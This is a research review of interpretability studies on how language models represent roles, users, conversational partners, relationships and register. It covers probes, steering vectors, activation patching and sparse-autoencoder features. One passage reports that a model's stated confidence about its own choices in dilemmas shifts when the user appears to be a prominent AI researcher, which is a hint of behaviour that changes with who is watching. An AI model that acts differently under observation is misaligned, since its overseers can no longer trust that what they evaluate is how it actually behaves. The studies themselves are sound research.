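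On 40 broad policy questions, Qwen averaged 4.90 before any steering, which left almost no room for an increase. Steering it downwards lowered the average only slightly, to 4.82, but lowered Llama's from 4.53 to 3.13. When asked about the mental health crisis, for example, the steered Llama recommended talking to a friend or a school counselor instead of addressing poverty and inequality. However, 42.5% of Llama's answers under downward steering were repetitive or incoherent.

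Random directions did not reproduce these shifts, so the axis has a specific effect. It's less clear that the effect concerns social position, because an answer could also gain points by changing its register. The judge's instructions listed an impersonal, institutional voice and confident, policy-like statements among the marks of a large-scale answer.

### Separating scale from formality

The same problem affects the axis. A World Bank president normally speaks more formally than a worried parent, and the researchers had averaged activations over whole replies. They ran two more experiments to find out how much of the axis reflected word choice.

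In one test, they gave every role the same reply to each question, up to 256 tokens written by the default Assistant, and recorded the activations as the model processed it as its own answer. An axis rebuilt from these activations still ranked the roles by level, with correlations of 0.934 in Qwen and 0.964 in Llama. The order therefore doesn't require differences in the wording of the replies.

In the other, they varied scale, emotion and formality separately. They wrote matching descriptions of speakers in eight fields. In housing, for example, the speakers ranged from one resident with housing needs to a national authority in charge of housing policy. They instructed each speaker to be neutral or urgent, and to use ordinary or formal language. They computed an axis from the neutral, ordinary prompts in seven fields and tested it on the eighth. The levels of scale stayed close to their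 proper order in every comparison.

Formality also affected the scores. Just before the reply began, the instruction to be formal raised Qwen's score by 5.0, about as much as promoting the speaker two levels, since each level added about 2.4. Part of this effect may come from the instruction's wording, "formal policy-style language", which hints at an institution. Either way, a high score on the axis could come from a powerful speaker or from an ordinary one speaking formally.

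The transfer between fields is also easier than it sounds, because the sentences for every field followed the same patterns. A direction that detected the words "national authority" in seven fields would also detect them in the eighth.

### Why the share of variance falls

After accounting for emotion, formality and field, the researchers also calculated the share of the remaining variation in scores that scale explained. In the table, "effect" is the change in score for each standard deviation of level (about 1.4 levels).

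| Where they measured | Qwen effect | Qwen share | Llama effect | Llama share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the role prompt | 3.14 | 0.937 | 0.70 | 0.743 |
| End of the question | 3.18 | 0.553 | 0.50 | 0.381 |
| Just before the reply | 3.34 | 0.864 | 1.49 | 0.714 |
| During the identical reply | 0.98 | 0.036 | 0.25 | 0.153 |

The figure of 0.937 is high partly because the researchers measured it at the end of the role prompt, before the model has processed the question. Its activations there are the same for all 24 questions, so almost nothing varies except scale. By the end of the question, Qwen's share has dropped to 0.553 because the questions add variation of their own, although the effect of scale is as large as before. The fall from 0.937 to 0.036 therefore doesn't by itself show that the model loses its role.

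The share then recovers just before the reply, which would not happen if the model were steadily losing information about its role. The model may gather that information when it has to start replying, as it might gather facts about Sherlock Holmes.

During the reply, the effect of scale shrinks to about a third of its earlier size in both models, though this comparison is rough because the researchers built a separate axis at each position. Much of a reply would be the same whoever was speaking. A central banker's position may matter only at a few words, such as those that announce a decision, and the model could attend to the prompt when producing them. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* offers some support from a different task, ranking documents. It found that role information sits mainly in early layers and reaches the task instructions in middle layers,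 but interacts little with the query or the documents.

The experiment may also exaggerate the fall, because it used the same reply for every role, and that reply was written in the Assistant's voice. A model in the role of a worried parent had to process 256 tokens that didn't sound like one, and replies in character might keep the role more active. No comparable figures exist for traits. If "aloof" and "warm" were tested the same way and their share stayed high throughout the reply, that would be a real difference between a trait and a position.

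### A chemist or chemistry?

A constitutional court justice and a central bank governor are at the same level on the Granularity Axis, so the axis can't explain how a model tells one job from another. In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) tried to find a separate vector for each of 29 roles, nearly all occupations.

For each role, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 128 short requests that someone in that occupation might make. The researchers computed the role's vector by subtracting a model's average activation on 128 general requests from its average on these. For the chemist role, they gave the model requests that a chemist might make but never told it that it was a chemist, so the vector could easily represent chemistry, or a user who is a chemist, rather than the model speaking as a chemist.

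They tested the vectors in seven models on 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. For each vector, they chose the layer and token position that most improved the score in the role's own subject, which makes the gains look larger. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the doctor vector raised accuracy in medicine by 4.8%, from 0.62 to about 0.65. The mathematician vector at triple strength raised accuracy in mathematics by 25%, from 0.24 to 0.30. Guessing among four answers would give 0.25. The electronics technician vector produced the same gain. At normal strength, the ecologist vector was the best one for electrical engineering and computer science.

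Removing a direction was no more selective, and the results don't resemble a double dissociation between occupations. Removing the doctor direction lowered accuracy by 25.8% in medicine, 22.2% in law and 21.8% in politics. Without the dentist direction, accuracy was barely above chance in every subject. Removing the mathematician direction barely changed accuracy, even in mathematics.

Potertì and colleagues also added each vector while asking the model what a diamond symbol represents. With a chemist vector, Llama described a small molecule. Claude judged that only 16% of the vectors that had improved scores produced an explanation related to the intended role. Even these vectors may represent the role's field rather than the role itself, because Claude had to check for content from the field, and any explanation about chemistry would pass for a chemist.

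Benchmarks are generally a poor test of roles. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) builds role-playing steering vectors from sparse autoencoder features and reports that they raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a commonsense test from 31.86% to 39.80%. The gain is useful, but it doesn't show that the model took on a role, because a model can reason better without one.

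### The same questions for every occupation

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, separated role from subject much more carefully. They told two models to adopt six occupations, including cashier, athlete and mergers lawyer. In each role, the models answered the same 90 questions, 15 from that occupation's field and 75 from the other five. They then subtracted the activation for the model's default answer to each question, which removes much of the subject matter.

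They then built one vector from a role's answers to questions in its field and another from its answers to questions outside it, such as a lawyer answering a cashier's questions. If the vectors represented only the subject of the questions, the two should have little in common. In Qwen2.5-7B, the in-field and out-of-field vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 when they came from the same role and 0.37 when they came from different roles. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.77 and 0.55.

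The researchers also deliberately included two pairs of similar roles. The mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law share a field but have different jobs, and their vectors were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama, where 0 would mean identical directions. The law professor and a general professor, who share only a job, were slightly further apart, at about 56 and 42 degrees. A shared field brought two roles at least as close together as a shared job did, so subject area is probably part of an occupational vector, though it can't be all of it.

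Adding the vectors raised the share of Qwen's answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%, about as much as a role prompt did. Adding a random direction had no clear effect. In Llama, steering raised the share by at most 7 percentage points. Llama also failed to produce coherent French when the researchers steered it with a French vector, so the weakness isn't specific to occupations.

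A direction shared by all six occupations accounted for 36% to 84% of each vector's squared length. It could be a general shift away from the Assistant, but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues didn't compare it with the Assistant Axis. The shared direction contributed little to steering. In Qwen, it gave a gain of 4.4 points on its own, compared with 16.9 for the part specific to each role.

The prompts described each occupation's habits and characteristic reasoning, so the difference between the lawyer and the professor may be due partly to the temperaments the prompts gave them.

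### Position or disposition?

On this evidence, positional roles look much like traits inside a model. Researchers can find directions for both by difference of means, steering either one works better in some models than in others, and formality affects both. Both also have an ordered line, so having one doesn't distinguish roles from traits.

The Granularity Axis might be a trait direction, because its role descriptions specify how people think as well as their social positions. The worried parent has a time horizon of days to months, and the geopolitical strategist thinks in decades and across continents, but a person in either role could think either way. To separate thinking from position, researchers could test descriptions of a parent preoccupied with national policy and a central banker who thinks about little except the family's grocery bill. The axis measures a disposition if the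 scores follow these preoccupations, and social position if they follow the roles.

A position should differ from a trait most in its knowledge of duties, and none of these experiments tests for that knowledge separately. Researchers could take a central banker's vector, subtract everything that trait directions can account for, add the remainder to a model with no assigned role, and tell the model that inflation has reached 9%. The model would say that it was going to raise interest rates if the remainder contained the position, whereas it would explain how higher rates bring inflation down if the remainder contained only economics.

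## Relational roles and the representation of the other party

A relational role, such as teacher to pupil, is more complex for a model to represent than an occupation. The model has to represent the other party, keep that party's role separate from its own, and represent how the two roles are related, so that a change in one affects the other. Researchers have studied each of these abilities, but apparently never all three in one experiment.

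### Replies that depend on the listener

Language models adjust what they write to the person they are addressing. *When Harry Meets Superman* (2025) tests this by hiding information about the listener from a judge who has to pick out the speaker's biography. Suppose the speaker is a young woman who loves cinema and the listener is her little daughter. A model that adapts will write like a mother talking to a child and may never mention films, so a judge who doesn't know about the daughter should find it harder to pick the right biography. The models did adapt to both the speaker and the listener, though without further training they tended to capture only surface traits.

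*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) studies pairs of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher. It first simulates conversations between two principals and between two teachers to measure each group's usual word use. If pronouns make up 1% of the words among principals and 4% among teachers, a principal who moves towards 4% when talking to a teacher is adapting. All the models except those in the GPT family adapted strongly, whether they played the higher-status or the lower-status role. But a model could get the same result by copying the other speaker's recent wording, without representing who outranks whom.

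*From Single to Societal* (2025) comes closer to testing the relational prediction because it covers every pair of personas, recording how often an agent with the first persona adopts the view of an agent with the second. These results can show whether a pairing has an effect beyond how readily one persona gives way and how persuasive the other is. Suppose nurses give way 10 percentage points more often than judges, whoever they are talking to, and everyone gives way to doctors 20 points more often than to cooks. The pairing itself matters only if these differences fail to predict some of the results, for instance if nurses give way to doctors far more often than expected.

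Even then, the grid wouldn't show how the model represents the pair. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched conversations in five models, with and without hints about the user's demographics. An internal signal correlated with how far the recommendations shifted, with coefficients of up to 0.87. When several hints appeared together, their internal signals largely combined, but the changes in the recommendations did not simply add up. A reply can therefore depend on a particular combination even if the model represents the parts separately.

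### What a model represents about its user

The best-known evidence that models represent their users comes from a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues. Probes trained on the activations of Llama-2-13B-Chat predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The researchers also built a dashboard that displayed these predictions and let people change them.

These probes are less convincing when compared with a text-only baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg trained a classifier on short word sequences from the same conversations, without using any activations. Its accuracy was 92% to 98%, depending on the attribute, compared with 94% to 98% for the published probes. The accuracy of every probe designed for reading attributes fell within the classifier's margin of error. The classifier did just as well when given only the user's side of the conversation.

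The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so the words alone were nearly enough to identify it. A model could produce these scores by representing its user or by representing only the words, so the scores neither prove nor disprove that it has a user model. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Testing the probes the same way would give them 10 to 24 percentage points of room to show that they detect something beyond the wording.

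A newer method starts from the model's own guesses about real users. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and about 58,000 texts, including real conversations. The method works as follows:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as income, emotional state and trust in AI. The researchers record the probability of each answer.
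2. A learned map compresses the activation at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. A second learned map adds those numbers to the activations of an identical copy of the model, which has seen only the question.
4. The researchers adjust the two maps, but not the model, until the copy's answers match the original's.

Because the copy never receives the conversation, it can get information about this user only through the 128 numbers. The researchers then edited the numbers, for example by moving them from the average for users the model took to be men to the average for users it took to be women. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits changed 78% of the answers about the attribute. An ordinary difference of means of the same length changed 21%, and a random direction changed 13%.

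Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers trained the maps on the same kind of multiple-choice question. The edits also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time, so they weren't very selective. Still, editing what the model had inferred about the user changed its open-ended replies, such as which film it recommended, and editing the user's apparent intent changed how it responded to a request with the same wording. These changes are much better evidence of a user model than a probe's accuracy, because they show that the model's replies depend on what it has inferred.

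Holmov and colleagues also found a problem with using short prompts to study roles. They trained ordinary probes on prompts that stated or strongly implied an attribute at the start. For Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit prompts. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since the labels for natural conversations were the model's own guesses. But the prompt "You are talking to a pupil" may well put a model in a different state from a conversation in which the user gradually turns out to be a pupil.

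When a role prompt doesn't mention the other party, the model may still represent a default one. The vectors for different users were all very similar, and when the researchers decoded their average, it described an apolitical European man with a middle income. The models assigned high confidence only to this default user's harmless intent, and the mix of conversations probably shaped the other traits. Still, if "You are a teacher" also brings in a default listener, an experimenter can't treat it as a prompt for a teacher with no counterpart.

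### Changing only the partner

Two studies keep the model's own role the same and change only the other party. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks with 280 user identities, each consisting of a name, an email address and a short professional background. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 stated what it would do in a dilemma and how confident it was that it would actually do it.

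Claude's confidence averaged 1.4 percentage points lower when the user was one of 70 well-known people in AI than when the user was an ordinary member of the public. It fell by less when the user had the same employer as one of them but an unfamiliar name. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5.0 points. In a follow-up with 24 models, 22 were less confident when the user had her name.

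These shifts are small, but they suggest that a model can use entity recall for the character it addresses as well as the one it plays. A model playing Watson might need what it knows about Holmes even though the user is playing Holmes. Zhong and colleagues measured only replies, so their results don't show whether the name triggers the same early steps as a factual question.

Rachel Metzgar, a doctoral student at Princeton, has examined a model's internals while changing only what the model was told about its conversation partner. In *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a talk on work in progress, Metzgar describes 2,000 five-turn conversations between copies of Llama-2-13B-Chat. The prompt told one copy that its partner was either a human, such as Gregory, or an AI, such as GPT-4, but the partner was always the same model. In 2,000 separate control conversations, the prompt used "a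 human" or "an AI" only as a meaningless code word.

The label changed the model's behaviour on 17 of 23 measures, while the code word changed none. The model asked more questions and used more filler words with a partner labelled human, and was more polite and positive with one labelled AI. Just before the model replied, the best probe identified the partner type with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the code word and 50% for chance.

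Metzgar then steered the model along the probe's direction while it answered 60 ordinary questions, and 13 of 21 measures changed. When asked how to get a neighbour to be quieter, the unsteered model gave a numbered list, while the model steered towards "human" produced chatty text full of smiles and giggles.

This rules out the simplest objection, that the probe only detects the words "human" and "AI". But the code-word prompts contained no names, so the probe might still be detecting the difference between the names "Gregory" and "GPT-4". By the time Metzgar recorded the activations, the model had also asked supposed human partners more questions than supposed AI partners, so a classifier that saw only the conversation might do well too. The talk doesn't report that baseline.

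The giggling reply also raises the possibility that the direction mainly represents casual language. Metzgar partly checked this by comparing the probe with directions for various concepts. Directions for ten aspects of mind, such as attention and emotion, matched the probe better than a direction for round and angular shapes did. The formality direction didn't match it detectably better than the shapes direction. This result is evidence against a pure register effect, although steering did change the text's register.

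Neither study assigned a relational role. "A human" and "an AI" are kinds of partner, and the model had no particular duty to either. Both studies also varied only one side of the interaction, but testing the relational prediction requires at least two speakers and two counterparts.

### Keeping speaker and listener apart

A model could represent a pupil well and still confuse the pupil's qualities with its own. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the two parties separately, using emotions instead of roles. The researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. For each of 171 emotions, they then found four directions, one for each combination of whose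 emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

| | Measured on the human's turn | Measured on the Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two "present speaker" directions for an emotion were very similar, as were the two "other speaker" directions, but the two pairs were nearly perpendicular to each other. So Claude has one direction for calm in whoever is talking and another for calm in the other party. If an activation had only these two coordinates, (3, −2) could represent a calm speaker and an agitated listener.

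Near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence by themselves, since random directions are usually nearly perpendicular too. The agreement between turns is harder to attribute to chance. Emotions that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other, which suggests that the two sets represent the same range of emotions for two different parties.

The researchers found the same separation when they replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names for two people, so it doesn't depend on the Assistant. The "self" is therefore whoever has the current turn. While Claude reads a pupil's message, the present speaker is the pupil, and when Claude starts to reply as the teacher, it is the teacher. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar alternation in factual representations when two copies of a model argued. A probe for "teacher" averaged over the whole conversation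 would mix the two parties, so researchers should compare activations at the same point in the same party's turn.

The start of the reply looks like a good place to measure. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's, such as one from a user who finds AI frightening. Emotion scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with scores just before the reply (0.11). The scores just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotion better (0.87) than the scores from the user's message did (0.59).

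The other-speaker directions seem to include some information about how the present speaker might react, so the model may represent a user's anger partly as something to respond to. If so, its representations of the two speakers are not fully separate, which would fit a relational role. But the main steering experiments used directions from third-person stories, which resemble the present-speaker directions, so they provide little evidence of how the other-speaker directions affect a reply.

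A role that should last for a whole conversation also differs greatly from a passing emotion. The researchers looked for a direction that would track a character's emotion at every token, whether or not it was relevant there. Their probe did well on held-out dialogues but responded to little recognisable emotion in ordinary documents. Claude seems instead to retrieve a character's emotion when it becomes relevant. In texts that described two people with different emotions, a later reference to one of them, such as "her", brought back that person's emotion in the later layers. Roles may work the same way, which would fit the weak trace of social scale that *The Granularity Axis* found during most of a reply.

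### Alice, Beth and Carol

A model could represent a teacher and a pupil separately without representing who teaches whom. The most detailed work on how models store relationships uses family trees. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open-weight models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the text implied. The larger models could work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on anything they had learned about particular people.

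A model could store "Alice has daughter Beth" in at least two ways. It could attach to Beth the fact that her mother is Alice, which Qin and colleagues call attribute tagging. Models appear to recall stored facts this way, adding Holmes's profession and address at his name. Alternatively, the model could store the family's structure separately and record which name belongs in which place, which Qin and colleagues call identity–structure binding.

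To find out which, they patched activations from one family into another:

1. They ran the model on "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and recorded the activations at every token and layer.
2. They did the same for "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona".
3. They took the recording of Alice's family and replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". They call the result a mosaic.
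4. They held the mosaic fixed and asked the model about Eve.

After the patch, the models treated Alice as Eve's mother. This is the expected result if they stored the family's structure separately, because the patch would then only put Eve's name in Beth's place. If they had instead attached the fact about her mother to Eve, the patch would have brought that fact along, and Eve's mother would still have been Daisy.

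More surprisingly, the models also treated Carol as Eve's daughter. The mosaic still contained the second "Beth", in "Beth has daughter Carol", so a model that read the patched text in order would have no basis for connecting Eve with Carol. Neither would a model that stored two separate mother–daughter pairs, because only the name "Beth" linked them. The best explanation is that the model has one place for the person who is both Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, and the patch put Eve in it. The same pattern appeared in all 14 kinds of task tested, including age comparisons, for every model that could do the task.

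The models handle a family relationship described in a prompt differently from a fact about Holmes. This supports the idea that relational roles need their own mechanism, but the facts about Holmes come from training and the family tree comes from the prompt. The difference may therefore depend more on where the information came from than on whether it concerns a relationship.

### The role-swap vector

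Qin and colleagues then asked how a name and a place combine. They proposed that the activation for name n in place s is roughly a sum:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_place(s)

Here φ_name(n) depends only on the name and φ_place(s) only on the place in the family. If this is right, moving someone from place s₁ to place s₂ changes the activation by the same amount whoever it is:

δ = a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ φ_place(s₂) − φ_place(s₁)

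The name cancels out of δ, which the researchers call a role-swap vector because adding it to one person's representation and subtracting it from the other's should swap their roles.

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers. Daisy's activation is (5, 4) in a text where she is the mother and (6, 1) in a text where she is the daughter, so δ = (6, 1) − (5, 4) = (1, −3). Alice and Beth, who don't appear in the texts used to compute δ, are the mother and daughter in another family, with activations (2, 7) and (9, 2). If the formula holds, Alice's activation as the daughter would have been (2, 7) + δ = (3, 4), and Beth's as the mother would have been (9, 2) − δ = (8, 5).

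The real experiment worked the same way, with activations from many layers. In most of the tasks and models tested, the models answered after the swap as if the two people had exchanged places. This is a stricter test than ordinary steering, because a vector that only pushed replies towards "mother" wouldn't give the right answers about both people.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found a similar arrangement in longer texts. One text gives the cities where Sean and Jose were born and where each lives now. At layer 15 of a Llama model, the activations for these cities formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation, so that "Jose" and "lives in" together picked out Berlin. Moving an activation along one of these directions shifted the model's answer towards the city in the next cell.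 Disrupting the grid sharply reduced accuracy, while disrupting random directions had little effect.

The grid numbers people and relations by the order in which the text introduces them, so experiments on roles could confound role with order of mention. If every prompt mentions the teacher before the pupil, a direction that seems to represent "teacher" may only represent "the person mentioned first".

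### Changing one side of a tie

When a teacher becomes a pupil's colleague, the pupil becomes the teacher's colleague too. A model that stored the relationship as a single item would update both sides together, but Qin and colleagues found that one side can change without the other. The models they studied use one set of internal links to get from a name to a place in a family tree, and another to get from the place back to the name. By editing only the links from Alice's place to her name, the researchers made models answer that Beth's mother was Daisy, which contradicted the models' unchanged answer that Alice's daughter was Beth.

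An experiment that changes how a model represents one party in a relational role also has to check how it represents the other. A patch might make a model identify the user as a school inspector while it keeps explaining fractions as if to a child. The patch would have changed the model's identification of the user, but that wouldn't be enough to show that the relationship had changed.

Qin and colleagues tested whether models work out an unstated relationship while reading or only when asked about it. They compared "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" with "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first text and her sister (or half-sister) in the second. They took the activations for the second statement from one text and patched them into the other. If the models had worked out Carol's relationship to Alice while reading, the patch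 should have transferred that relationship, but mostly it didn't. The models seem to have stored each stated link and combined the links only when a question required it, although some results, especially for family trees, suggested that they combined them while reading.

If a role prompt only implies a relationship, the model's activations may therefore not represent it until the model needs it. For example, if the prompt says that the user's father was the speaker's old teacher, a probe for the implied tie might detect nothing at the end of the prompt but detect it clearly at the start of a reply about the father.

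### From people in a text to the model and its user

These ties are all between people the model reads about, whereas in a relational role one party is the speaker whose words the model is producing and the other is the user. Nobody seems to have shown that the model represents "you" and "the user" in the same kind of structure as Alice and Beth. Sofroniew and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that it does, since Claude used the same emotion directions for two people with generic names as for the human and the Assistant. But those directions only distinguish the two parties and don't show how one is related to the other.

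The additive formula might also seem to contradict the relational prediction, which says that the effect of a new counterpart should depend on the speaker. It doesn't, because the formula adds names to places, and the tie is part of the place. For a speaker s and a counterpart c, a similar sum would be

a(s, c) = φ_speaker(s) + φ_counterpart(c) + φ_tie(s, c)

The earlier comparison of a detective and a journalist cancels the first two terms and leaves only differences in φ_tie.

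A direct test could use the role-swap vector. The model would read either "You are Ruth and the user is Anna. Ruth teaches Anna the violin" or the same text with "Anna teaches Ruth the violin". The user would then write, "Shall we start with the scale?" Both versions contain the same words, so a classifier that only counted words could not tell them apart. Researchers would compute the vector from stories about other teachers and pupils, varying which of the two was mentioned first, then add it to the model's representation of Ruth and subtract it from that of Anna.

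As the teacher, Ruth should listen and correct, and as the pupil, she should play and ask how it sounded. If a vector taken from stories switched her behavior from one role to the other, the model would be using the same structure for its own relationships as for other people's. If the vector changed only the answer to "Who is the teacher?", the model would represent the relationship without using it to produce Ruth's behavior. Applying the vector to Anna alone would then test whether changing Anna's role is enough to change how Ruth behaves.

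The researchers would have to check that Ruth hadn't simply become warmer or more distant. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) changed both qualities in Qwen3.5-4B by adjusting a single internal coordinate, without changing the character prompt. A model could handle many relational roles by adjusting its warmth to suit the listener, although this wouldn't let Ruth keep track of whose turn it was to play. Adjusting warmth would require a trait direction and some information about the user, but no representation of the relationship.

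## Registers and surface style

A violin teacher will probably write to a pupil's parents more formally than she speaks to the pupil. Her register changes while her temperament and job stay the same.

The linguist Michael Halliday used "register" for variation in language that depends on how it is being used, as opposed to dialect, which depends on the user. He described the situation that shapes a register by its field (the activity or subject), tenor (the relationship between the people involved) and mode (the channel, such as speech or writing). The teacher's letter has the same field as her lessons but a different tenor and mode. Because register depends partly on tenor, we shouldn't expect registers and relational roles to separate completely.

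In 1988, Douglas Biber counted 67 linguistic features in texts from 23 registers and looked for features that tend to occur together. He found six dimensions and named them after what their features usually do in a text (*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, 2026). The first runs from involved to informational production, and the second from narrative to non-narrative (*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, 2025). A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts, so Biber's scores would make a good baseline for a register probe.

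Emotional tone is not a register under either account. "I am delighted to accept" and "yesss, count me in" express the same joy in different registers. Individual style, such as a fondness for semicolons, is also distinct from register.

### Word cues or an abstract property

The prediction for registers has two versions. In the word-level version, a model has learned that "dude", "gonna" and "vibes" often occur together, so each makes the others more likely. In the abstract version, the model represents the situation as informal, and that representation makes informal words more likely.

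In English alone, a representation of casual register is hard to tell apart from a set of slang-word detectors, because both would produce the signature predicted for registers. They differ when vocabulary alone is not enough. A detector for a word with both a slang and a literal sense will respond to both senses, and a list of English slang shouldn't help a model sound casual in Thai.

### "Fire" in English, Hebrew and Russian

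*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) used both of these tests on words that have a literal and a slang sense in English, Hebrew or Russian. In English, "fire" can mean a blaze or describe a good film, and the Russian word for "gun" can also mean something like "banger". The 8,621 examples cover 130 words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian.

They then ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B-IT and decomposed its activations at the ambiguous word into 131,072 sparse autoencoder features. They did this at layers 9 and 20. Each feature's score was the difference between how often it was active in the two senses:

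Δ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

For example, one feature at layer 20 was active on 59.9% of English slang tokens and 7.8% of literal ones, for a score of 52.1 percentage points. The same feature scored 21.2 in Hebrew and 27.5 in Russian.

The researchers listed the 100 highest-scoring features for each language and compared the lists:

| Feature appears in the top 100 for | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
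|---|---|---|
| All three languages | 9 | 10 |
| Exactly two | 32 | 30 |
| Only one | 209 | 210 |

Across 10,000 random shuffles of the slang and literal labels, the three lists shared an average of 0.74 features and never more than 7. The observed overlap is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but it is small, since more than two thirds of the features on the lists each belong to only one language.

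Kialy and colleagues describe the shared features as a geometrically coherent subspace. At layer 20, the average cosine similarity between these features was 0.152, nearly eight times their typical similarity to random features. But a cosine of 0.152 means an angle of about 81 degrees, so the features are still nearly perpendicular. They look more like a loosely related group than a single direction for informality.

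### Steering in languages the features didn't come from

To see whether the shared features affect what the model writes, the researchers averaged the ten from layer 20 into one steering vector. They added it at different strengths while Gemma completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", in nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. These are the correlations between steering strength and formality, where a negative number means that steering made the text less formal:

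| Source languages | Correlation | New languages | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.506 | Japanese | −0.508 |
| Russian | −0.505 | Thai | −0.499 |
| Hebrew | −0.398 | German | −0.458 |
| | | Amharic | −0.437 |
| | | Hindi | −0.425 |
| | | Georgian | −0.328 |

The vector worked about as well in the six new languages as in the three it came from. Average formality in the new languages fell from 0.548 at the formal extreme to 0.245 at the informal one, with most of the change on the informal side. Vectors made from random features had almost no effect in English or German, the only languages the researchers tried them in.

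GPT-4o-mini's ratings are less reliable for some languages than for others. They correlated with a human rater's at 0.80 in German but only 0.37 in Russian, and nobody checked them in the other five new languages. About 10% of completions also switched to another language, usually English, and this happened more often when the steering was towards informality. Some of the apparent transfer could therefore be English slang in a Thai sentence, for example. Language switching can't explain the whole effect, because Japanese had one of the strongest correlations and more than 95% of its completions stayed in Japanese.

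The result is strong evidence against the simplest word-level version, because it is not obvious how detectors for slang words in English, Hebrew and Russian could make Georgian less formal. The steering also did more than insert words from the dataset. When steered towards formality, the model continued "Yo, that party was" with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people". This continuation contains no rare or formal words, but it sounds much less like the speaker of the opening.

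A weaker word-level explanation remains possible, in which the words are English and the model translates them. About half of the shared features most strongly promote informal English expressions such as "dudes", "vibes" and "swag". One feature distinguished slang from literal uses in Hebrew and Russian but not at all in English, yet it still promoted "crazy" and "gonna". Kialy and colleagues accept that the shared features may work partly as a hub anchored in English. If so, the model might represent informality as something close to English slang, which its later layers express in the language it is writing.

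The language-specific features may encode how each language expresses informality, while a small shared core may control whether the model writes informally. Researchers could test this by removing the core and steering with only the Russian features. If the Russian text still became less formal, the core would not be necessary, and the model would have separate mechanisms that happen to overlap.

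### Slang is more than informality

Using the same word in both senses controls for its spelling, but the two senses still differ in meaning. Calling a film "fire" is informal, but it is also figurative, expresses praise, and suggests something about the speaker. A feature that tracked any of these properties could have scored well.

Praise is probably the easiest to separate from informality. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), one person wrote formal and casual versions of sentences about ten events, each with a good and a bad outcome. A direction learned from other sentences ordered the formal and casual versions correctly in 18 of the 20 pairs, nine of the ten with good outcomes and nine of the ten with bad ones. Only about 9 of 2,000 random directions did as well. The set is tiny and has a single author, but the result suggests a model can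 represent formality separately from whether the news is good.

Nobody has ruled out figurative meaning in the same way. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 sentences containing idioms, such as "bite the bullet", with 20 ordinary ones. A classifier given 15 numbers from each layer's activations distinguished the two sets with up to 97.5% accuracy in a small Llama model. In a small Gemma model, accuracy was highest (85%) at the input layer, before the model had combined any words, so much of the difference there must have come from vocabulary. Even so, models clearly have information that could separate literal from non-literal uses, and some of Kialy and colleagues' features may use it. Adding formal figurative examples, such as "the fire of her oratory", would show whether the shared features respond to slang or to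 metaphor.

The scores also pool all the words in a language. If "bomb" is usually slang in the data and most other words are usually literal, a feature that only detects the concept of a bomb would score well. The Hebrew and Russian words for "bomb" are both among the five most frequent slang terms in their languages, so such a feature could appear on both lists. This may be one reason Hebrew and Russian shared more features with each other than either did with English, though Kialy and colleagues suggest the cause is the smaller amount of training text in those languages. Scoring each word separately and then averaging would remove the problem.

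Register is harder to separate from the speaker's identity. The highest-scoring shared feature at layer 20 promotes "dude" and "homie", but also "rappers" and "streetwear". The last two words are tied to a social group rather than to informality, which in Halliday's terms puts them closer to dialect than to register. Steering with this feature might make a model sound like a particular kind of young person rather than just informal.

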